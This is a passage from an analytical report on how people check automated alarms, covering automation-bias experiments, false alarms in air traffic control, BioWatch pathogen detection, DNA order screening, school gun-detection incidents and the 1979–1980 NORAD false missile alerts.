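The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on this in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what seems to be the same study in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced when they needed to press something.

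Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed prompt six times and gave a wrong prompt six times. The students knew that it could make both kinds of error, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The table shows how many events each group handled correctly on average. The figures for wrong prompts were calculated by subtraction from the reported errors and scores.

| Type of event | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
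|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

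The students with the aid did better overall because it helped them with the ordinary events, although *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), in the trade magazine Aviation Today, presented the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. If missing an unannounced event were more than about three times as bad as any other mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. In attack monitoring, such a miss could easily be worse than that, but a system that examines 50 million people could not be replaced with manual checks.

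This setting also made it easier to check the machine, because the correct answer was always on the same screen, whereas a health commissioner deciding about a possible pathogen release has no gauge that is always right.

#### Advice from AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to advice from AI in a military task. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds, with some features hidden, and decided whether the aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

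Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well during practice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

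The curve is limited evidence about automation bias, because changing an answer is a good decision when the advice is right, and switching less often doesn't prove better judgement. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given them 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. The high end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

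In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the figures were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

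Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they did not test this. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the other participants, and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences. A better test would compare cadets before and after the training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and take this as a sign that people distrust algorithms. The figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. It covers 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they would have received AI advice by chance.

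The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. For a system that looks for attacks, trusting the machine when it raises no alarm may be the more dangerous mistake, and there is less evidence about it. People may also make this mistake more often as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

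### When most alarms are false

Frequent false alarms may make people too sceptical of warnings, just as reliable machines may make them too trusting. This is the "cry wolf" effect, named after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming when he calls. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes an experiment in which student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while a display warned them of other traffic. As the display became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with its warnings less. They also steered better, so ignoring the warnings had a benefit as well as a drawback.

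A study of working air traffic controllers, however, did not find that frequent false alerts led them to ignore real ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded to real ones more slowly or less often, or that aircraft came too close more often at those centres. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded.

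This shows that many false alarms need not lead people to ignore real ones, but air traffic controllers are unusually well placed to avoid that problem. A controller is already watching the aircraft, probably knows what the alert is about, and can check it at a glance. A reviewer at an AI company or a passenger-data unit usually knows nothing about a person until the alarm arrives, and checking it may take half an hour.

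The controllers' alarms were also right about half the time, which is extremely good by the standards of attack monitoring. Other studies have found air traffic alerts to be less accurate. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated from the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft between airports were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African system to be false. That system's precision, about 0.6%, is much closer to what an attack monitor can expect. It would be useful to know whether controllers there still respond promptly to real alerts, but with only two in 11 months,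 it would take decades to collect enough cases.

It is sensible, up to a point, for reviewers to pay less attention to a system that is usually wrong. But they risk discounting its alarms as a group and no longer looking at what distinguishes one from another. A commissioner who has seen fifty false BioWatch results should doubt the next one, but much less if three neighbouring collectors are also positive.

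### Do people and machines do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This challenges the usual reason for having a person check a machine, which is that each will catch the other's mistakes. Pairs tended to beat both the person and the AI alone when the person was better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse at choosing between options, which is what a reviewer does, than at creating something new.

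In Skitka's simulator, students working alone got 83.7 of the 100 events right. The aid alone would have got 88 right, and students with the aid got 88.7. A student who followed the gauges whenever they disagreed with the aid could have scored close to 100, but students rarely used the gauges to correct the aid's mistakes.

To improve on a machine, a person has to know when to overrule it. Someone who is worse than the machine at the task will often be bad at spotting its mistakes, particularly if both rely on the same evidence. This is another reason to give reviewers evidence the machine did not have, such as a patient's test results after a positive air sample.

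An average score also doesn't show which mistakes remain. A person working with an automated system might score slightly lower and still be preferable if the person prevents the worst errors, such as arresting a man because he shares a name with a suspect. Experiments that count all mistakes equally can't show whether this is the case.

### Covert tests at airports

Airport checkpoints are among the few places where the whole system has been tested with realistic threats. In 2015, the press reported that US checkpoints had failed about 95% of covert tests in which undercover Department of Homeland Security staff tried to get banned items through. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 95% for baggage screeners, apparently from these reports, and 30% for radiologists.

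A covert test measures the combined performance of the scanner, the rules for searching people and the screener, so this alarming number does not show how well people read images. Even a perfectly attentive screener would have missed an object that the scanner never displayed. The testers were also trying to beat the system and knew a good deal about it, as a capable attacker might, whereas a volunteer in a laboratory looks for objects that nobody has tried to hide.

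Rarity alone is unlikely to explain such a high miss rate. Untrained people in laboratories miss 40% or somewhat more of rare targets, and the radiologists missed 30%. Something else must have gone wrong at the checkpoints, and just telling screeners to concentrate would probably have fixed little of it.

### What helps

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Filming people made them better at the task overall but left the effect as large as before.

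One change in the instructions did eliminate the effect. Researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target, without asking whether a target was there. But this method flags an item in every bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

#### Short bursts and inserted tests

Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher, and only one worked. In that one, the researchers inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common, and told people after each of these images whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images, where they received no feedback. They also raised more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

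Becker and colleagues compared these bursts with single test images scattered through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among 12 shapes, most of them slightly crooked Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained a T. Some students also received a burst of 50 extra images, half of them with a target, and others received 50 extra images with targets, spread throughout. Both methods produced about the same increase in the share of rare targets that students found. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the increase in false alarms that Wolfe's group found may be avoidable, at least in a simple task.

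In later experiments, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test images. Eye tracking suggested that the tests drew students' eyes towards shapes that resembled the targets they had been seeing, rather than making students look at more of the shapes or demand less evidence. A further experiment suggested that feedback was not essential, and that the tests worked by making targets seem more common.

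Many countries already require something similar at airports. Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Agencies use it mainly to train and monitor screeners, and in the United States those who fall below a monthly standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues suggest that it may also help screeners find real weapons. If their results carry over, it will help most with weapons that look like the test pictures and least with devices nobody anticipated.

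In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not increase cancer detection compared with having two people read each image, which is already common practice in some countries. Test cases might still be useful where an agency can't afford a second reader for everything.

Adding invented threats creates considerable extra work when each review is slow. In the list of 50,000 harmless people and 50 attackers, an agency would have to add about 5,500 invented attackers for a tenth of the files to contain a threat, which was the rate in Becker's ordinary images before the tests. At half an hour each, the invented files would take 2,750 hours to read, or 11% more work. Somebody would also have to write them well enough that reviewers could not tell them from real cases. An airport screener can deal with a test image in seconds, so the same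 remedy takes much less time there.

#### Breaks, colleagues and training

Regular breaks are a simpler remedy for long watches. Mackworth found that people's performance declined over two unbroken hours of watching, but not when they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests. Such breaks make sense for guards and missile-warning officers, who have to catch signals as they happen. It is less clear that they would help reviewers who miss threats because real ones are rare, since a rested reviewer still hardly ever sees one.

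Adding a second person reduced the low-prevalence effect in some experiments but not in others. Skitka tested whether it would reduce automation bias by having 144 students work at the flight simulator alone or in pairs. The pairs made no fewer mistakes. However, the second student also had to do multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more.

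In the same experiment, Skitka tried telling students that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. Neither made a measurable difference. Some students learned before they started that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what the two kinds of error are and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events the aid failed to announce.

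#### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

A reviewer could also record a judgement before seeing the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and about 18% of the civilians' answers still changed when the AI gave wrong advice in an easy round. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments do not show how much recording an answer first helped. It does let an agency count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgement because the machine gave a different one.

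This is hard to arrange in attack monitoring, because a case usually reaches the reviewer only after the software has flagged it. The agency could withhold the software's score and reasons, and mix in some cases the software had classified as harmless, so that the reviewer would have to decide without knowing which cases had been flagged.

Such a mixture would reduce the temptation to follow the alarm, but it would rarely uncover an attacker the software missed. If one attacker remained among 50 million unflagged people, a random sample of 10,000 would have a one in 5,000 chance of including that person. To find out what the software misses, the agency would have to test it on invented attackers and count how many it flags.

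## How are alarms checked before anyone acts, and where does the checking fail?

Because any one reviewer makes mistakes, agencies usually have several people check an alarm before anyone acts on it. Whether this helps depends on what each person can find out that the others couldn't, how long they take, and whether their conclusion reaches the people who act. BioWatch's procedure is slow and unusually well documented. A company that makes synthetic DNA can hold an order for days while it checks the customer, but a person who sees a possible gun on a school camera has only seconds to check.

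### From a filter to a conference call

A BioWatch laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) describes two rounds of testing. Technicians first run one test for each threat agent. If a test is positive, they run several more for that agent, each targeting a different stretch of its DNA. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result".

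After this result, a local committee of health officials, emergency services and others works with federal officials to judge whether the public is in danger and how to respond. Despite its name, the result does not commit anyone to a particular action. The table combines GAO's accounts of the testing and of what follows a positive result.

| Step | Who does it | What they can learn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
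| Sampling | An unattended collector | Nothing yet | Up to 24 hours |
| Retrieval | A local crew | Nothing yet | Up to 4 hours |
| Both rounds of tests | A public health laboratory | Whether the filter holds matching DNA | Up to 8 hours |
| Local assessment | The local committee | Known threats, results of further laboratory work | Varies |
| National call | Local and federal officials | What other agencies know | Usually 1 to 2 hours after the local call |
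| Medicines | Authorities outside BioWatch | Who was exposed | Varies |

The first three rows show why GAO gives the delay as 12 to 36 hours. If a microbe lands on the filter just before the crew collects it, only the 12 hours of transport and testing remain. If it lands just after the crew has put in a fresh filter, it stays there for 24 hours before collection, making the total 36. A release at a random time of day would therefore take about 24 hours to detect, on average, if transport and testing took the 12 hours GAO allows.

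None of this includes the time officials need to decide what to do. They may want the laboratory to grow the microbe to find out whether it is alive and which antibiotics would kill it. They also have to work out who was exposed, whether to evacuate the area, and where to hand out medicine. According to GAO, one official told a National Academies workshop that he took an extra hour for his own assessment before any national call.

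### 149 alarms and no attack

From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 actionable results, or about one a month. GAO reports that none had any link to an attack or a threat to public health. All the alarms were false, even though the false-alarm rate per filter was extremely low. At the present rate of 235,000 filters a year, one alarm a month would be one for every 19,000 filters.

All 149 came from the tests for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia. Most were for *F. tularensis*, and scientists attribute these to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Before BioWatch, nobody had a reason to find out how common such relatives were where the collectors now stand.

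The second round of tests should have caught the mistake, but it checked the same filter for more DNA of the same kind. A close relative that shares one stretch of DNA with a dangerous bacterium may well share several. Until late 2011, the tests in both rounds also came from the same source, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). For both reasons, the second round came close to repeating the first.

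The programme then changed its tests. The table sets those changes beside the yearly counts that GAO published.

| Period | Actionable results | Changes to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 71 | |
| 2008–2010 | 59 | Tests for *Brucella* dropped in March 2008 |
| 2011 | 14 | Stricter limit for a positive result from August; new first-round tests from November |
| 2012 | 5 | Tests that separate harmful from harmless *Francisella* added in December |
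| 2013–2014 | 0 | |

The December 2012 tests show how a second check can be useful. They used the same filter as the earlier tests but checked whether the *Francisella* on it was a kind that causes disease, which the earlier tests had not done. They can't account for the whole improvement, because the yearly count had already fallen from 23 in 2010 to five in 2012.

Some of that earlier fall may have come with a loss of sensitivity. The stricter limit reduced the number of times a laboratory could copy the DNA before it had to call the result negative. GAO explains that a lower limit generally produces fewer false positives but also makes a test less likely to find an agent that is present. Two years without an alarm could mean that the tests had become better at recognising harmless bacteria, or partly that they had become worse at finding anything. GAO did not try to separate these explanations,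 and it noted that the count had varied widely in earlier years for no known reason.

DHS can't test the system by releasing anthrax in a city, so it used chamber tests, harmless stand-ins and computer models. Its officials said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO concluded that DHS had not shown this with any defined level of statistical certainty. DHS disagreed, replying that it already linked the detectors' known sensitivity to a measure of how much of the population the network covers. That measure helps in deciding where to put collectors, but it doesn't resolve GAO's doubts about the sensitivity figures used to calculate it.

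The two agencies also disagreed about what to call the 149 results. DHS officials had publicly denied that they were false positives, arguing that the system had detected something real, even if it was harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reported that CDC scientists did call them false positives. The distinction matters to a laboratory manager, because detecting a related organism's DNA is a different fault from contaminating a sample, but it matters very little to a health commissioner, because there is no attack in either case.

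#### What the officials' record shows

Local officials repeatedly chose to disregard alerts, sometimes after hours of tense deliberation, according to the Los Angeles Times. The human check worked in the sense that they used other evidence to correct a mistake that two rounds of laboratory tests had missed.

The record of correctly dismissed alarms is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. An official who dismissed every alarm without reading it would have been right all 149 times. The record shows that officials can resist a false alarm, but not whether they would recognise a real attack, because they have never faced one. Each correct dismissal may also have made the next one easier, for the same reasons that people miss rare targets in laboratory experiments.

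False alarms will probably continue. The National Academies concluded that PCR-based detection can't be permanently rid of false positives, because bacteria evolve and new relatives of the target bacteria keep appearing. They recommended that the programme keep testing its methods against an updated collection of these relatives.

### Whether to treat, evacuate or wait

Acting on a false alarm could mean closing an airport, or giving thousands of healthy people antibiotics, which would cause side effects in some of them and use up some of the stockpile. Health officials at several workshops were especially worried about their credibility, because people who have taken pills for nothing may not come to collect them the next time.

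Waiting to confirm an alarm is also dangerous. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a grant notice for the cities that run the collectors, cites an estimate that many people exposed to anthrax would become critically ill within about two days. If the laboratory needs the full 36 hours, officials have about 12 hours left to confer, decide and start handing out medicine.

Distributing medicine faster can sometimes save more time than shortening the laboratory stage. GAO describes a model of an anthrax attack in which officials either detect the attack after two days and take ten days to distribute medicine, or detect it after five days and take two to distribute it. More people die in the first case because the total delay is 12 days rather than 7. A city could therefore lose lives by moving money from distribution to faster sensors.

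The value of speed also depends on the microbe. Sandia National Laboratories modelled attacks for DHS and found that if an agent takes more than seven days to cause symptoms, detecting it after 4 hours has much the same outcome as detecting it after 36. The model left out the possibility that preventive medicine works better the earlier people take it, so it may understate the benefit of early detection. Still, an extra hour of checking does much less harm with some agents than with others, and by the time of the call the officials know which agent the laboratory has found.

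Officials could also use the hour to open a distribution centre and call in its staff while the laboratory runs further tests, then send everyone home if the result is negative. This would mean paying some overtime, but a day's delay in distribution after a real attack could cause many deaths.

### What became of BioWatch and its replacements

The cancelled "laboratory-in-a-box" would have shortened the early steps but added work to the later ones. It would have tested the air six to eight times a day. If each test had been as likely to give a false result as a daily one, a network that had raised one alarm a month would have raised six to eight. GAO reports that local health officials expected an increase of this kind. They also said they would need complete confidence in a machine that sent them results without anyone interpreting them first. DHS acknowledged that local staff would have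 to review the data around the clock, but left their pay out of its cost estimates.

In 2018, DHS cancelled another attempt to improve BioWatch because it judged the technology neither feasible nor affordable. It then planned to replace the whole system with Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), which would have combined continuous air sensors, software to detect anomalies, and devices for testing samples on the spot.

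GAO's *Biodefense*, its 2021 report on BD21, warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals similar to those of a dangerous microbe. DHS hoped that software would filter these out, but nobody had developed such software for detecting microbes in a civilian city. Under the plan, a fast but rather unreliable sensor would raise the alarm, and a different kind of test would check it. This staged procedure made sense, but it could have worked only if the software had left few enough alarms for people to test.

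DHS postponed its main decisions on BD21 to allow more planning. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department also paused the programme pending an assessment of its capabilities. GAO's main recommendation in 2015 was that DHS should establish what BioWatch can detect before trying to upgrade it. GAO eventually closed that recommendation as "not implemented".

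The original BioWatch system was still running in more than 30 metropolitan areas in April 2026. DHS was then offering up to $10 million for field work in 17 of those areas, but only for May to July, and any later money would depend on available funds. The office that managed BioWatch no longer exists after a reorganisation. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* lists $83.7 million for 2026 under a "Biological Support Program" that moved from that office to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The listing does not name BioWatch, but most of the money is probably for it, since the amount is close to what the system costs each year. AFCEA reports that the president's 2027 budget would keep funding BioWatch and revive the office inside the government's cybersecurity agency.

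Several groups want a better system than BioWatch. *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, published by a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2026), calls for replacing it with a National Biothreat Surveillance System. The New York Times argued in November 2026 that the government had never significantly updated BioWatch and had cancelled improvements for lack of money.

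In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) objects that this leaves out much of the history. He writes that one company offered an improved version years ago, but it cost more and DHS was not equipped to test such offers properly. He adds that Congress held the department back and that nobody wanted to close a system that might one day detect a real attack. The official reasons for the cancellations fit his version fairly well. Money was part of the reason in both 2014 and 2018, but each time DHS also doubted that the new equipment was good enough to buy.

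If DHS's prize competition produces an algorithm that can find unlisted threats, its alarms will be harder to confirm in the laboratory. A laboratory can confirm a positive result for tularaemia with a test made for that disease, but it has no ready-made test for an organism nobody has seen before. Officials will depend much more on other evidence, such as patients with unexplained illness.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

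Researchers routinely order custom DNA sequences from companies. Someone could misuse this service to obtain part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, so many companies screen their orders. Software compares each sequence with those of regulated organisms and flags matches.

A specialist then reviews each flagged sequence. As with BioWatch, harmless relatives of dangerous microbes can cause false alarms, because the two share many genes and the match may be to one with an ordinary function in both. If the specialist is still concerned, the company checks the customer. It may confirm that the person works where they say they do, and ask what the DNA is for and whether the institution has approved the work. It can then fill, refuse, or report the order. Under American guidance, companies should contact the FBI about orders they find suspicious.

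The customer check considers the customer's employer, previous work and stated purpose. These might distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a would-be attacker who orders the same sequence from a dangerous virus, which further analysis of the sequence could not do. Most people who order such sequences have a legitimate reason, so the check mainly clears them.

Waiting is also much safer here than it is for BioWatch, because the company keeps the DNA while it makes enquiries. If the delay proves unnecessary, the scientist loses some days of work and the company can then ship the order. The company can therefore reasonably hold an order on quite weak grounds, but it needs stronger grounds to refuse the order or report the customer to the police.

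The software costs little to run for each order, and most of the expense is the specialists' time. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 2% of them, and a specialist needs half an hour to review each flagged order. The reviews would take 1,000 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. A large company could easily afford that, but a competitor that skipped the reviews would save the salary and deliver sooner. That is a good argument for requiring every company to do them.

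Governments have been moving in that direction unevenly. In 2024 the United States adopted a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 then required officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Britain published voluntary guidance for companies in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

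### Gun-detecting cameras in two schools

Gun-detection software scans video from a school's existing cameras. When it finds a shape that resembles a gun, it sends the image to a reviewer, who may work for the vendor or the school district. If the reviewer confirms the gun, the school locks its doors and the police come. The reviewer usually has one image or a short clip and must decide within seconds, because a real gunman could start shooting at any moment.

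One evening in October 2025, the software at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, mistook a student's snack packet for a gun. The district's safety staff reviewed the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alarm. But the principal, who had apparently not noticed the cancellation, reported the alarm to the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed officers arrived, handcuffed the student and searched him.

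The software made a mistake that everyone should have expected. The reviewers corrected it, but the failure came afterwards. The alarm had gone to several people at once, which is sensible when seconds matter, and they did not all respond to the correction in the same way. The principal's decision was reasonable if she believed the alarm was still open, and so was the officers' caution if they believed they were about to meet an armed person. By the time the officers arrived, each person in the chain was relying on the one before, and nobody had checked back with the reviewers.

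A better detector would make such incidents rarer, but it wouldn't have fixed this procedure. A more careful reviewer wouldn't have fixed it either, since the reviewers had already reached the right answer.

In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a girl in the cafeteria and then himself. The school had gun-detecting cameras, but the software did not detect his gun, apparently because of where he was in relation to the cameras, so reviewers had no alarm to check. Because reviewers see only what the software flags, a school needs another source of warning to guard against this kind of miss, such as students who report a threat or staff who notice a weapon.

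### What a sound procedure needs

Each check should add new evidence. If an air filter tests positive, that evidence could come from a neighbouring collector or a hospital's patients, and if a DNA order is flagged, it could come from the customer. A school has fewer options in the time available, but a reviewer can look at the same person from a second camera, or at the seconds before and after the image that set off the alarm. Asking a colleague to look at the same still picture helps a little, but if one person mistakes a shadow for a gun, the other is likely to do the same.

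While an alarm is being checked, people should start with the steps that are easiest to undo. A company can hold a parcel, a city can call in the staff of its distribution centres, and a school can lock its outer doors. Under the cost rule, a minor, reversible step is worth taking on much weaker evidence than a drastic one. Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. Police can take handcuffs off, but they can't undo the experience of being arrested at school, and an armed approach to a frightened teenager could end in a death.

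Checks also need a time limit and a rule for what happens when it runs out. The right default differs between systems. If a DNA company can't complete its checks, it should hold the order rather than ship it. If nobody has reviewed a possible gun within, say, 30 seconds, the school should probably treat it as real, because the reviewer may have left the desk and the harm from waiting could be terrible. For BioWatch, the limit should depend on the agent, since a few hours matter more for a disease that kills within days than for one that takes over a week to appear.

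One named person should make the decision, with a deputy to cover absences. BioWatch spreads the decision across a local committee and a national call. Consulting that many people makes sense because they hold different evidence and legal powers, but a group can discuss a doubtful result for hours, and each member may assume that someone else will speak up. The group can instead advise a single decision maker, such as the health commissioner. At Kenwood, the safety staff could close the alarm and the principal could in effect reopen it, without either knowing what the other had done.

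Anyone who has seen a gun themselves must still be free to call the police, even when one decision maker has been named. Only people whose sole evidence is the system's alarm should have to ask the decision maker whether the alarm is still open before they pass it on.

A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alarm, including people who heard of it second-hand. The system can send the cancellation through the same channel to the same list, and repeat it until each person confirms having read it. The system can't do this for a police officer whom the principal telephoned, so anyone who forwards an alarm also has to forward the cancellation. As a further safeguard, the police dispatcher can call the reviewers while officers are on their way, since the call takes less time than the drive. AI companies that report a user to the police also need a way to withdraw the report.

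When cancelling an alarm, the reviewer should also explain what they saw. "Cancelled" on its own could mean that the object was a snack packet, or that the reviewer could no longer find the person on camera. The officers should turn back in the first case, but probably not in the second.

Exercises can show whether all this works, if someone measures the results. DHS runs many BioWatch exercises, but GAO read its summaries and could not identify any effect on how much response times vary. A school could learn a lot from a drill in which it raises an alarm, cancels it a minute later, and counts how many recipients know it is over.

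## What have past false warnings and missed attacks shown about the people deciding?

Missile-warning officers have faced false alarms that could have ended far worse than the one at Kenwood, and declassified records describe some of them almost minute by minute. Other inquiries examine cases in which officials had signs of a real attack and did not act on them. People usually conclude from these cases either that human judgement saves us from faulty machines or that people are the weak link.

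### A training scenario on live screens

In 1979 the US missile-warning system used two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and radars on the ground picked up the missile itself some minutes later. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this pairing a fundamental feature of the design, because each kind of sensor can check the other. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take much less.

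On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow got into the live system. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House file, contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some warnings directly from the sensors, and officers there noticed within a minute that these did not match NORAD's. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches.

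A senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the president. According to Brown, the participants judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, whereas Kimball (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he wrote it within two weeks for a president who could check it, but he also had an interest in making the system look sound.

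The best-known story about these alarms is hard to match to a particular incident. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes it from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later CIA director. In Gates's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call about roughly 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing.

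The National Security Archive dates the three calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates blames an exercise tape, which fits the November alarm. But the hour of the calls fits June better, and three calls would have been hard to fit into the six or eight minutes that the November alarm lasted. Neither of Brown's reports to Carter mentions the calls, so the story is weak evidence about how officials handled either alarm.

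Press reports said that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD no longer connected test computers to the live system unless it had first warned everyone concerned. It then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

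The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials sent a reply that one State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting.

### A faulty chip

The next false alarms began on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD started a technical investigation, and nobody raised the alert.

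At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Brown told Carter that this happened less than two minutes after the first false display (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). Land-based missiles then replaced the submarine-launched ones on the screen. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen also began to show missiles, including 220 shown as having already landed.

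The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also triggers precautions. Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. As at Kenwood, one part of the organisation was still responding to an alarm that another had already dismissed. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

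NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the false missiles reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had changed its software after the first incident to catch the error, but the change did not work.

A 46-cent chip caused the false warning. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it showed nothing unusual, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Brown later told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests, though the engineers who examined it still concluded that it was to blame.

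NORAD changed the format of the line check and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC had ordered its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of an attack, but now required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first. These changes dealt with known faults, but about four years later auditors told Congress that false events had not stopped, in testimony summarised in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

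Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data. The officers had good clues that the data was false, since the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern expected of an attack, and the command posts' screens showed different information.

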